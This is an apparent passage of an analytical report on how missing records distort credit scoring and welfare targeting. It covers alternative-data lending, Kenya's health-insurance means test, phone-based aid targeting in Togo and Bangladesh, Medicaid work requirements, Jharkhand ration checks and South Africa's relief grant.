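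The 8-point figure comes from a simulation, and no lender has tested it. The simulation assumes that risk and noise follow bell curves and that competition leaves lenders with no profit. The estimates mainly concern people who were refinancing a mortgage, and the evidence from bank examinations is weaker for low-income applicants. The paper dates from May 2021 and its data end in 2017, so newer scores may perform differently. Nearly everyone in the study already had some other loan, so the study provides good evidence about people with thin files but little about people with no file.

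### Testing the main remedy

If thin files make scores inaccurate, the obvious remedy is to add data from outside the credit bureaus, called alternative data. Singhal and ElShazly mapped 448 firms that build scores from such data and interviewed more than 30 people in the business. The most common inputs were transactions from mobile money, digital wallets, shop payment terminals and bank accounts. They say they did not evaluate how well the models perform. For that reason, and because the IFC invests in lenders in these markets, their report is better evidence of how firms build scores than of whether the scores work.

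In a 2012 study by Turner and colleagues, adding alternative data to the files of thin-file borrowers improved the credit standing of 64 percent and worsened that of 1 percent. Among people who already had a score, 25 percent moved to a safer category and 6 percent to a riskier one. Most changes favoured the borrower, but these figures measure changes in standing, not repayment, and higher scores are more accurate only if the people who receive them go on to repay.

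Payday lenders make small, expensive loans that last until the borrower's next wage, and they often don't report to the main bureaus. Blattner and Nelson obtained payday records from FactorTrust, a specialist bureau, and added them to the real credit files in their models. The gap in accuracy between groups did not shrink, probably because the new records repeated information already in the old ones. Earlier research had found that the average payday applicant was behind on more than half of the balances in their ordinary credit file.

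Bank statements show how regular someone's income is and whether money runs out before the end of the month. *AI-BAAM* (2025) proposes using them to score small Malaysian firms with thin credit files. Mobile money records can serve the same purpose for people without a bank account. Eshandi, a Zambian lender, gave the IFC data on more than a million applications from 2024, for loans averaging about $20. Its model uses applicants' mobile money histories to score them from 0 to 1. Eshandi automatically approves anyone above 0.9 and usually rejects the rest.

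Singhal and ElShazly conclude from Eshandi's data that such scores can reveal women's reliability. Women scored higher than men of the same age and type of location, but by about 0.0006 on the 0-to-1 scale, which would change almost no decisions at a cut-off of 0.9. Singhal and ElShazly also note that 25 percent of female borrowers had received four or more loans, compared with 22 percent of men. Repeat loans are weak evidence of good repayment when the lender uses its own score to decide who gets them, and the data come from a company that sells scores.

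Patterns in call records predicted whether people in a Latin American sample repaid small loans, according to a 2020 study by Björkegren and Grissen cited in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026). The same paper cites a 2019 study of M-Shwari, a loan service on Kenyan phones. In that study, about 34 percent of eligible people took a loan, and access to the service made people roughly 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income. The benefit of the loans is substantial, but it doesn't measure how accurate the scores were.

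A delivery app has records of what its users order and what its couriers earn. USAID (2024), the US aid agency, reports on a project that used data from such an app to score people with little or no credit history, with separate models for men and women. The models predicted default more precisely than others built on alternative data, but the agency calls its findings preliminary.

Rent records would help the most obvious group, tenants who pay on time but whose payments don't count toward their credit scores. The one recent estimate that includes rent is based on synthetic data. In *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features*, Denknalbant, Sezdi and Kutlu (2026) used public statistics and an OpenAI model to generate 100,000 fictional residents of Istanbul. Adding rent, phone, shopping and similar data to basic facts such as age and income raised the AUC of their best models by about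 1.3 percentage points, for example from 0.952 to 0.965.

The researchers used seven rules to decide which of their fictional residents defaulted. The rules drew on rent relative to income, how often people replaced their phones, and how much their shopping varied. A model given data on rent, phones and shopping was bound to do better than one without it, because those facts had helped determine who defaulted. The result shows that the software can recover a pattern the researchers put in the data, but it provides no evidence about how real tenants repay.

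### What a survey of East Africa can show

Kanziga and colleagues' own study uses data on real people but none on loans. The data come from surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda between 2016 and 2018, of whom 14 percent had a bank account. The model predicts whether someone has an account from facts such as age, education, type of job and access to a mobile phone. The surveys contain no mobile money records.

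The researchers compared a simple scorecard with boosted trees and with a hybrid, in which the trees correct the scorecard's errors. They defined a thin-file group by low education, no phone and no formal job. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| | Everyone tested | Thin-file group |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scorecard | 0.854 | 0.782 |
| Boosted trees | 0.873 | 0.856 |
| Hybrid | 0.869 | 0.840 |

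A more flexible algorithm recovers most of the accuracy that the scorecard loses on thin files, which appears to contradict Blattner and Nelson. But only about 37 of the 1,559 people in the thin-file group (2.4 percent) had a bank account, and the margins of error for the three methods overlap.

A larger problem is that the model predicts account ownership, which Kanziga and colleagues use as a proxy for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all. They acknowledge that ownership also depends on whether a branch or agent is nearby. A reliable farmer two hours from the nearest bank may have no account, and the model would be correct to predict that. A lender that used the prediction to screen applicants would then refuse the farmer for living far from a bank.

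The study is more useful as a demonstration of how a missing phone can affect a score. In the hybrid, the trees' corrections are much harder to explain to an applicant than the scorecard's points. The researchers singled out predictions in which the scorecard supplied less than 70 percent of the total, which covered 66 percent of rural people and 48 percent of urban people. The gap by education was wider, at 68 percent of people with primary schooling or less and 36 percent of the rest, while men and women were almost equal. Having no mobile phone was the most influential input to the trees. But the thin-file group as a whole did not depend more on the trees. The scorecard supplied an average of 72 percent of the total for that group and 70 percent for everyone tested, probably because it already predicted with high confidence that few people in the group had accounts.

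### New sources bring new blanks

Each alternative source has its own coverage, and the people it misses overlap with those the credit bureaus miss.

| Source | Who may still have a blank | What the applicant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or wallet transactions | People paid in cash, or through a relative's account | A list of purchases, which can reveal illness, religion or gambling |
| Rent payments | Tenants who pay cash, or whose name isn't on the lease | Address and housing history |
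| Phone records | People with no phone, a shared phone or a new SIM card | Contacts, movements and sometimes messages |
| Platform records | People who find customers in person, or work through someone else's account | Earnings, working hours and customer ratings |

Using alternative records to score some applicants can hurt those who have none, as it did the cash workers without phone records in the earlier example. Under a system based only on bureau files, the trader was one of many people without a record. As more people acquire alternative records, those without any will look increasingly unusual, and lenders may infer too much from the gap.

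A shared record can hurt a borrower more than having no record. Eshandi's model treats frequent betting as a sign of risk and school fees as a sign of reliability. If a married couple uses one phone, the husband's bets could lower the wife's score. Singhal and ElShazly warn that a model that ignores sex can still have this problem, because women in some places are more likely to depend on shared devices. Eshandi's model may also give someone without children less credit than an equally careful parent, because the record correctly shows no school fees.

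How much privacy applicants give up depends on the lender. Besides text messages, some credit apps read location data or photos. Vexi's model uses how often applicants press the backspace key while entering sensitive details such as income. Sub-K, an Indian company that serves women with very small businesses, has carried out more than 150,000 assessments by video, some of them as remote "house visits". It is also testing software that analyses recorded conversations and estimates repayment risk from a borrower's possessions, housing and emotional tone. People with full credit files can usually borrow without having their homes assessed.

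People also change their behaviour when they learn what a lender is watching. Singhal and ElShazly mention applicants who might drop social media contacts to improve a score. A trader who hears that betting on a phone counts against borrowers can bet in cash instead, and the lender will then see a cleaner record even though the trader's habits haven't changed.

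## Welfare programmes that predict income nobody recorded

A lender can refuse a loan to the market trader it cannot score, but a government that wants every household in a national scheme has to assign each one an income. In Kenya only 17 percent of workers have payslips, according to Africa Uncensored's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), yet a 2023 law makes every household's health-insurance premium depend on its income. Under the rules described in allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), employers deduct 2.75 percent of gross pay from salaried workers. For everyone else, the Social Health Authority estimates income from a questionnaire about housing and household members, and charges 2.75 percent of the estimate. The minimum premium is 300 shillings a month (about $2.30).

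The clerk therefore pays a share of recorded income, while the trader pays a share of predicted income. Prediction errors affect only people without payslips.

### How a proxy means test works

A formula that predicts a household's income or spending from visible traits is called a proxy means test. Margaret Grosh, a World Bank economist, helped to formalize the method in the mid-1990s for countries where few households had reliable income or tax records. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes how agencies usually build one:

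1. Interviewers visit a sample of households and record what each one spends, what it owns, how it is housed and who lives there. They ask about spending because people report it more accurately than earnings.
2. Analysts fit a regression, which gives each trait a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the spending in the survey.
3. Everyone outside the sample answers questions about the traits only, and the formula fills in the spending.

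This is imputation for nearly a whole population, with the survey households standing in for everyone else. Kenya's version predicts the logarithm of spending per person, which keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit:

ln(predicted spending) = starting value + weight₁ × trait₁ + weight₂ × trait₂ + …

Adding on a logarithmic scale means multiplying in shillings, so a weight of 0.10 raises predicted spending by about 10.5 percent.

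Africa Uncensored illustrates the formula with an invented couple who grow maize in rural Murang'a County, have two children and earn 11,000 shillings a month. The amounts below show how their answers change the prediction.

| Answer | Change in predicted income (shillings) |
|---|---|
| Own their home | +3,287 |
| Own a phone | +2,970 |
| Have electricity | +2,139 |
| Finished secondary school | +1,667 |
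| Own a radio | +1,234 |
| Iron roof | −1,710 |
| Concrete floor | −2,338 |
| Nine other answers | +461 |

The formula puts their income at 18,500 shillings, so they owe 509 shillings a month instead of 303. They have just had a bad harvest, but none of the answers reflects it. People can still have a house and a phone after losing the income that paid for them, so this kind of formula is slow to detect a loss.

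### Rebuilding Kenya's formula

The Kenyan government published its formula in March 2024 without listing the traits. Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and the *Guardian* asked for the details under Kenya's access-to-information law, and the authority replied only after the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November 2025 it disclosed 43 variables and named the formula's training data, a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, but withheld the weights.

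The reporters obtained the survey and estimated the weights themselves. They separated urban from rural households, as the authority does, and fitted a regression to 80 percent of each group. They predicted spending for the remaining 20 percent and compared the predictions with the survey's figures. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

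| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| R-squared, urban households | 0.66 |
| R-squared, rural households | 0.46 |
| Poorest households with spending predicted too high | 80% |
| Poorest households predicted correctly | 16% |
| Wealthiest households with spending predicted too low | Over 60% |
| Exclusion error, poorest 40 percent | 39% |
| Exclusion error, poorest 25 percent | Over 50% |

Exclusion error is the share of poor households that the formula classifies as not poor. Most of the overprediction occurs because the formula pulls its predictions towards the average. In the earlier example with an R-squared of 0.46, households with 15,000 shillings would typically pay 74 shillings a month too much, and households with 25,000 would pay 74 too little.

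Kenya's results are not unusually bad for this method. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency in which such formulas missed between 44 and 71 percent of poor households across four countries. *Social protection in Kenya*, a United Nations University working paper on designing a test for the same purpose, reports a lower exclusion error of 25.9 percent for the poorest 40 percent. For the poorest quarter, it reports an exclusion error of only 2.7 percent but an inclusion error of 29.7 percent. An agency can nearly always miss fewer poor households by admitting more that are not poor, so an exclusion error means little without the inclusion error.

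The formula is more likely to miss poor households that have electricity, have a head who finished secondary school, are in a prosperous county, or are made up mostly of women. Households with these traits are less often poor, so the formula predicts higher incomes for all of them, including those that are poor. An elderly farmer and his wife surveyed in Murang'a sometimes skipped meals. But their covered toilet, radio and one year of vocational school raised their predicted income, and the formula would have charged them over 2.5 times the correct premium.

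The reconstruction may differ from the system in use, because the authority could have cleaned the data, filled in missing values or adjusted the predictions without disclosing it. The reporters also tested the formula on answers given to survey interviewers. Real applicants fill in a form that affects what they pay, so some may leave out a radio or a bicycle. The authority says it tries to prevent this by drawing answers from government databases. Underreporting would lower predictions, so actual overcharging could be smaller than in the audit. The central finding is still fairly reliable, because it depends on the type of formula the authority disclosed, not on the exact weights.

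### The warning before launch

The authority had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to examine the system before it opened in October 2024. In its report, which Africa Uncensored obtained, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It said the survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and that several economic shocks had hit Kenyans since the interviews. No newer national data was available, so the consultants proposed adjustments that improved predictions for low-income households by 7 percent in their own tests, but they did not guarantee an overall improvement.

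The main change was to predict income in two steps. One model would sort households into low, middle and high income, and a separate model for each tier would then place them in a narrow income band. Extra rules would override some results. For instance, any household whose head was retired, not working or a housewife would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings.

When the reporters rebuilt this version, it placed 47 percent of households in the correct band, compared with 54 percent for the original formula. It also overcharged a larger share of low-income households, probably because the second step cannot undo a mistake in the first. If each step were right 70 percent of the time, both would be right for only 49 percent of households. The consultants' more favourable result came from a different survey, so the two tests do not strictly contradict each other. It is unclear whether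 the authority ever adopted the change. In November 2025 it told the reporters that it was using the original formula.

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government knowingly prioritised classifying richer households correctly over classifying poorer ones correctly. Khaoya reasoned that a rich household charged too little will never report the mistake, while a poor household charged too much can appeal.

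The argument has some force, since an appeal brings in information the formula lacks. But the people who need to appeal have no income records and little else to support their case. A wage of 11,000 shillings is much easier to prove than a failed maize harvest. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, used the automated appeal line while pregnant and received a refusal with no reason, according to Lighthouse Reports.

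### The authority's defence

The authority replied on 6 May 2026 that the old system was worse. In a statement quoted by Nairobi Leo, it pointed out that an informal worker earning 10,000 shillings used to pay a flat 500 shillings, or 5 percent, while someone earning a million paid 1,700 shillings, or 0.17 percent. The comparison is fair but limited. The next table shows both fees for informal households, assuming the formula predicts their income correctly.

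| Monthly income (shillings) | Old flat fee | New premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 300 (6%) |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 300 (3%) |
| 20,000 | 500 (2.5%) | 550 (2.75%) |
| 30,000 | 500 (1.7%) | 825 (2.75%) |

If the predictions are correct, poor households pay less under the new premium than under the old fee. But the premium exceeds the old fee whenever predicted income passes about 18,200 shillings, whatever the household really earns. A household that earns 10,000 shillings but is predicted to earn 20,000 would pay 5.5 percent of its income, slightly more than before. It also can no longer stay out of the scheme, as informal workers could under the old one. The person earning a million shillings probably has a payslip, so the government could have corrected that part of the unfairness without predicting anyone's income.

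The authority also says it groups households into bands and charges each household the lowest rate in its band. This could offset some of the overprediction, but the reconstruction of the original formula does not include this step.

Its other evidence is that 92 percent of informal households owe 850 shillings a month or less. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that 45 percent owe between 300 and 500 shillings and 47 percent owe between 501 and 850. More than half therefore owe more than the old flat fee of 500 shillings. Some of them can surely afford it, but the figures don't show how many because they don't compare premiums with household income. A health volunteer in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers owe 650 shillings, which is within the range covered by the 92 percent but can be a tenth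 or more of income for those below the poverty line.

The formula was still in use in November 2026. For the period to March, the authority reported 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector, 4.2 million from the formal sector and 4.78 million active contributors, according to allAfrica. If employers were paying for all the formal members, only about 600,000 informal members, or one in twenty, would be contributing. This estimate is rough, and people stop paying for many reasons besides a wrong premium. In July, President Ruto announced plans to drop means-tested university funding, and a senator urged him to do the same with the health scheme, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026).

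### Predicting poverty from phone use

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo tried a way to choose aid recipients without the questions about every household that a proxy means test requires. The government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images to find the poorest districts, then predicted each phone subscriber's spending from call records. To register, people used a short text menu and entered a voter ID number. Those who qualified received five monthly payments by mobile money. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that 485,977 SIM cards were registered over ten months and that 49,083 registrations met the criteria.

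Pritadrajati reports that in the rural programme, this approach identified 47 percent of poor people, compared with 33 percent for a method that chose recipients by location alone. This cut exclusion error, the share of poor people missed, by 21 percent, from 67 to 53 percent. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of research in this field, gives a range of 4 to 21 percent for this reduction, depending on the geographic method used for comparison. A 4 percent cut would mean that the best of those methods already found about 45 percent of the poor.

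Fifteen percent of people lived in households without a phone. They had no call records to analyse, no way to register and no account to receive the money, so a better model could not have reached them.

For *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues ran a broader comparison in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly planned to pay the poorest 21 percent of households about $300 each. They measured spending in 5,006 households and checked how many of the poorest households each method would have identified. The phone model used 1,578 statistics about calls, texts, movements and data use, while the proxy means test used 45 household traits.

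| Method | Share of the poorest 21 percent found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Phone records | 32% |
| Ranking by a community meeting | 26% |
| Location | 24% |
| Random choice | 21% |

Phone records did better than location in both Togo and Bangladesh, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. Togo's programme had no up-to-date household survey to use instead. In Bangladesh the proxy means test had near-ideal conditions, with fresh data from the same villages and no limit on which traits to use. Kenya's formula, applied nationwide years after its survey, would probably lose some of that advantage.

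Missing records mattered less in Bangladesh than in Togo. The phone model could not rank 6 percent of households, because they gave no number, refused consent or gave a number that was not in the phone companies' data. Aiken and colleagues placed all of them last. If these households were as likely to be poor as anyone else, placing them last excluded 6 percent of the poorest group. Ranking them as accurately as the rest would have raised the share of that group the model identified by only about two percentage points, from 32 to 34 percent. Most of the model's errors involved people whose phone use was recorded but did not predict their spending well.

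Putting unranked households last still treats missing records as a sign of wealth, for which the survey found almost no support. The 4 percent of households without phones spent an average of $6.49 per person a day, after adjusting for local prices, compared with $6.15 for those with phones. In a real programme, the same rule would also rank people last for keeping their call records private.

When interviewers asked people how well off they were compared with their neighbours, the answers matched actual spending more closely than the phone predictions did, with a rank correlation of 0.40 against 0.23. Nothing depended on those answers, however, and people would have a reason to understate their wealth if money depended on what they said.

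Visiting every household improves accuracy but uses money that could go to the poor. This cost matters most when a small budget has to cover a large population. Aiken and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for costs, phone records would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes.

### Ranking households from government databases

Indonesia ranks households through a national registry, DTSEN, which divides them into ten equal groups, or deciles, from poorest to richest. Officials use the deciles to decide who receives aid. The national statistics agency predicts each household's spending from more than 30 variables. As Jumar (2026) points out in *Mempersoalkan Akurasi Data untuk Akses Subsidi*, the registry does not measure what each household earns or spends.

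In the late summer of 2026, many households complained that they had been placed in the wrong decile. Zahdomo (2026) reported in *Penyebab Desil DTSEN Berubah Drastis Terungkap, Apakah Bansos Batal Cair?* that the social ministry had traced sudden changes to 12 million records from the family-planning agency. A household could apparently move up or down because an office had added data, even if its living conditions had not changed. The ministry promised that aid would continue, but ten days later Wibowo (2026) reported in *Salah Desil Bisa Kehilangan Bansos, Ternyata Ini Biang Keroknya* that some vulnerable people had lost aid after being placed too high.

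Khalisha (2026), in *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget*, reports that the statistics agency then acknowledged a 23 percent error rate in its spending model. This could mean that predictions miss true spending by 23 percent on average, which would put many households near the middle in the wrong decile, since spending there differs little from one decile to the next. It could also mean that 23 percent of the households that qualify for aid are left out, in which case the registry is doing better than the Kenyan formula did in the audit. The agency denied a more serious charge, that it had set the deciles to make poverty look lower. Maharda (2026), in *Getting social assistance targeting right*, argues that the complaints are a reason to refine the registry rather than abandon it. That seems right if the alternative is older data, but refining the registry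 requires knowing which households the model gets wrong, and a single error rate doesn't identify them.

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh is trying to do without household surveys. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur built a "Family Score" that assesses living conditions from data the government already holds. According to Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026), the institute says its models outperform conventional surveys at low additional cost. Judging how much better they are would require a more reliable measure of living conditions than the surveys, such as detailed spending diaries from a sample of families.

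The state's proposed family card gives an idea of what such databases contain. It would combine 25 categories of information on 14 million families, including vaccinations, caste certificates, ration cards, scholarships and pensions, according to South First's *Andhra Pradesh to introduce Smart Family Card as single gateway* (2025). Most of these are records of dealings with the government. A family with no pension or scholarship on file may not need one, or may never have managed to get one. A model that learned mainly from families who didn't need one would rate those who couldn't get one as comfortable. In December 2025 the state began a door-to-door survey, which could find some of the families its databases miss.

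### When a record costs people money

A record of steady pay can end a welfare benefit, so people may have reason to avoid having their pay recorded, whereas the trader seeking a loan would nearly always gain from a record of good conduct.

Pritadrajati studied Indonesia's cash transfers of 2005, 2008 and 2013, which compensated poor households for cuts in fuel subsidies. In the first year after the later rounds, employment among recipients fell by about 2 percent relative to its average, and formal employment fell by about 8 percent. Recipients had become less likely to take formal jobs, but had not left them in significantly larger numbers. The effect was modest and soon faded.

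Pritadrajati's explanation is that the later rounds used employment status and occupation to rank households, so people near the limit may have feared losing future aid if they took a formal job. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because payments did not fall as earnings rose and recipients may not have known how the ranking worked. The Uruguayan evidence that Pritadrajati cites is easier to interpret because that programme explicitly tied eligibility to registered earnings. Formal employment fell there. Neither result means that cash transfers make people idle, and a review of seven randomized trials in six countries found no systematic evidence that they discourage adults from working.

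Suppose the trader's sister earns 15,000 shillings a month from unregistered work and receives a transfer of 2,000. She is offered a registered job at 16,500. If registered pay ends the transfer, the job would leave her 500 shillings worse off, so she turns it down. When she later applies for a loan under the first invented scorecard, she misses out on 50 points because she has no record of a steady income. The transfer rule contributed to that missing record by discouraging her from taking registered work.

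Such choices also make the data less reliable for everyone else. An agency that looks only at registered earnings is using the closed-world reading, so a shopkeeper with good unregistered takings will look as poor as someone with no work. If officials respond by treating every missing payslip as a sign of hidden income, they will wrongly suspect the many people who have none. Housing and possessions are harder to conceal than pay, which is one argument for a proxy means test despite its errors.

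Kenya's formula creates a weaker version of the same incentive. It tends to underestimate the income of better-off informal workers, so they gain a little by staying off the payroll. Poorer informal workers would pay less if they had a payslip, but they have no employer to issue one.

Pritadrajati notes that machine learning could strengthen these incentives by making it cheap to reassess households often. Under a yearly review, a farm labourer can take a registered job for one harvest month without much risk. If an agency updated its predictions from payroll data every month, the family might lose its aid because of that one payslip, even though the work had already ended.

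## Welfare programmes that require a matching record

A registered job can put an Indonesian household's aid at risk, but in most American states a federal law will soon make low-income adults' health insurance depend on showing that they work. Programmes with such a requirement search databases for a particular record, whereas a proxy means test predicts income from housing or possessions. They then approve, question or refuse the claim depending on the result of the search.

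### Where a blank becomes a "no"

A matching check usually has four steps:

1. The agency takes the claimant's identifiers, such as a name, date of birth and ID number.
2. It searches a database for an entry with the same identifiers.
3. If it finds one, it compares the contents with the programme's condition, such as 80 hours of work in a month.
4. If it finds no entry, or the entry lacks the fact it needs, it follows a default rule, which may be to approve the claim, ask for more information or refuse.

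The search can fail because a clerk misspelt a name or because an employer paid in cash and reported nothing. A wage file may also show someone's pay but not their hours. None of these gaps shows that the person didn't work. The programme treats a gap as a "no" only in the last step, if it refuses by default. This closed-world reading is sound only if the database covers every way of meeting the condition.

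Failing a condition is different from failing to prove that one meets it. Suppose a work rule applies to 1,000 adults.

| | Record found | No record found |
|---|---|---|
| Works enough hours | 700 | 200 |
| Works too few hours | 0 | 100 |

An agency that cuts off everyone without a record will count 300 people as having failed the work rule, although 200 of them met it. Its files show only the total of 300, so someone has to ask the people themselves to find out who met the rule.

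### Arkansas in 2018

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, had no work requirement until the first Trump administration let states try one. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, approved work-requirement plans in 13 states. Only Arkansas and Georgia put theirs into effect, according to CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026).

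In June 2018, Arkansas began requiring adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting with those aged 30 to 49. They had to report their hours through a website unless the state's own data showed that they were exempt or already complied. More than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019.

The health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. They estimated that over 95 percent of the people targeted by Arkansas's work requirement already met it or should have been exempt. The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, and employment did not increase significantly. The 95 percent estimate covers everyone targeted, so the share was probably lower among those who lost coverage. The survey also relied on people's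 own accounts of their work. Even so, the results suggest that many people lost insurance because of problems with reporting rather than a failure to work.

Georgia still runs its programme. CMS concludes from the two states' experience that participation depends partly on whether people know about the requirement, understand it and can easily report what they do.

### The national requirement

A law of July 2025 extends the requirement to most of the country from January 2027. It applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in the part of Medicaid that states added voluntarily, which covers nearly 20 million people. According to a summary, CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), they must do one of the following:

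- work, volunteer or attend a work programme for 80 hours a month, or combine these with part-time study
- enrol in education at least half-time
- earn at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25

The exemptions include parents of children under 14, people who care for a disabled person, and people too ill to comply.

The state has to search its data before it asks anyone for documents. It checks whether the person is exempt, then looks for any activity that would satisfy the rule.

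| Source | What it can confirm |
|---|---|
| Payroll data and the income data the state already uses for Medicaid | Pay, and sometimes hours |
| Food aid and cash welfare agencies | That the person meets those programmes' work rules |
| Colleges and schools | Enrolment |
| Medical claims from the past 12 months | Illness or addiction treatment |
| Veterans' records | Total disability |

If the search fails, the state sends a notice of noncompliance, and the person has 30 days to show that they meet the rule or are exempt. If they don't, the state can refuse or end their coverage. This chance to respond softens the default, but the notice's name blurs the distinction between failing a condition and failing to prove it. When the state sends the notice, it knows only that it couldn't verify compliance.

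### Cash and self-employed workers

The federal definition of work includes work for money, work in exchange for goods or services, and unpaid work, but the available data cover much less. CMS acknowledges that current financial sources cannot verify every type of work and sometimes leave out hours. State wage records come mainly from employers' unemployment insurance filings, so they normally omit self-employed people, including most gig workers. Tax returns cover more of these workers but arrive too late to show what someone earned last month.

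Two hypothetical cleaners each earn $15 an hour. One works 39 hours in a month for a hotel that reports its payroll, earning $585, so the state can confirm compliance without contacting them. The other works 90 hours for five households that pay cash, so the state finds no record of the work and sends a notice.

Until the end of 2027, each state may accept the second cleaner's own account or require documents. From 2028, it must generally require documents if they are "reasonably available" and accept other information if they aren't. CMS's example of someone unlikely to have documents is a person who looks after disabled parents at home. Each state decides what other information is sufficient, so one could accept a signed list of hours while another requires letters from all five households.

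A partial record can help, because a state that knows someone's pay but not their hours may estimate the hours by dividing the pay by the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A cleaner with $380 in recorded wages would get credit for 52 hours and would need to prove only 28 more to reach 80. If the cleaner earns $15 an hour, $380 is pay for only about 25 hours, so the conversion is generous to people with a payroll record, but it doesn't help those whose recorded pay is zero.

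Illness can be as hard to prove as cash work. According to the Associated Press's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026), at least six states are demanding documents immediately, although federal rules let them take people's word in the first year. An applicant may be too frail to work but, without insurance, unable to afford the doctor's visit that would prove it and qualify them for coverage.

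ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that states may now wait until 1 July 2027 before denying benefits, though they must still carry out the checks. They have until 11 December to decide, and about a dozen have said they will wait. During the delay, a state could interview a sample of the people it failed to match and find out how many were working.

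Food aid gives some reason for concern. The same 2025 law extended the work requirement in SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy groceries, to more adults. Participation fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, and state officials blamed their own difficulties in applying the new requirements. The national decline includes people who didn't meet the rules, people who met them but couldn't prove it, and people who left for other reasons, so it doesn't measure wrongful losses.

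### Identity checks and food rations in Jharkhand

Some programmes require a matching record to confirm who people are, rather than how they have behaved. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, poor households use ration cards to get subsidised grain from local shops. The state tied this system to Aadhaar, India's national ID number, which is linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The state wanted to stop officials and shopkeepers from diverting grain, known as leakage, which they did partly through "ghost" cards in the names of people who don't exist.

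In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the changes using randomized and natural experiments. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that the researchers also surveyed a sample of the ration cards the state had cancelled between 2016 and 2018 and found that close to 88 percent had belonged to genuine households.

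A matching check can catch every ghost card and still cancel mostly genuine ones. Suppose a district has 1,000 cards, of which 20 are ghosts, and none of the ghosts has a matching ID. If 15 percent of the 980 genuine households also lack a match, because of a spelling error or a number that nobody linked to the card, the state will cancel 147 genuine cards along with the 20 ghosts. Genuine households then make up 88 percent of the cancellations. These numbers are invented, but genuine households will be the majority of cancellations whenever those without a match outnumber the ghosts.

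The economist Jean Drèze and co-authors object, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint checks reduced leakage, when the study contained none. An earlier version of the paper largely supports them on this point. In the randomized part, requiring a fingerprint at the shop did not reduce leakage by itself, and people who hadn't yet linked an ID to their card received 10 percent less. Leakage and benefits to households both fell later, when the government began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. The researchers had not randomized that change, so the evidence that it caused the fall in leakage is weaker, though still substantial.

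### When a deposit counts as income

In South Africa, by contrast, finding a record counts against the claimant. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults aged 18 to 59 whose income is no more than 624 rand. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, and about 8 million people now receive it.

The social security agency searches government databases for signs of other support, such as a tax record, unemployment insurance or a student grant. People who have left a job or a course may still appear in them because nobody recorded that they left. A 2021 report by a South African research unit estimated that this caused the agency to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 percent.

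The agency also asks banks how much money entered each applicant's account that month, and refuses anyone whose deposits exceed 624 rand. The bank data show the amount of each deposit but not the reason for it, so the agency in effect counts every deposit as income. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), an opinion piece on the grant, describes someone with no job who is refused after collecting relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. Such an applicant's month might look like this.

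| Deposit | Amount (rand) | Income? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pay for washing neighbours' clothes | 300 | Yes |
| Relatives' contributions to the funeral | 4,000 | No |
| A brother's share of the electricity bill | 150 | No |
| **Total the agency counts** | **4,450** | |

The applicant's true income is 324 rand below the limit, but the agency's total is seven times the limit. Keeping the funeral money in cash would have avoided the problem, so people with fewer bank records have an advantage here.

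Two campaign groups challenged the rules, and Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them in January 2025. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Other financial support counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it. He declared the database and bank checks, the requirement to apply online and the 624-rand limit unconstitutional. He also struck down a rule against submitting new evidence on appeal, which would have stopped the person in the example from using an appeal to explain the funeral money.

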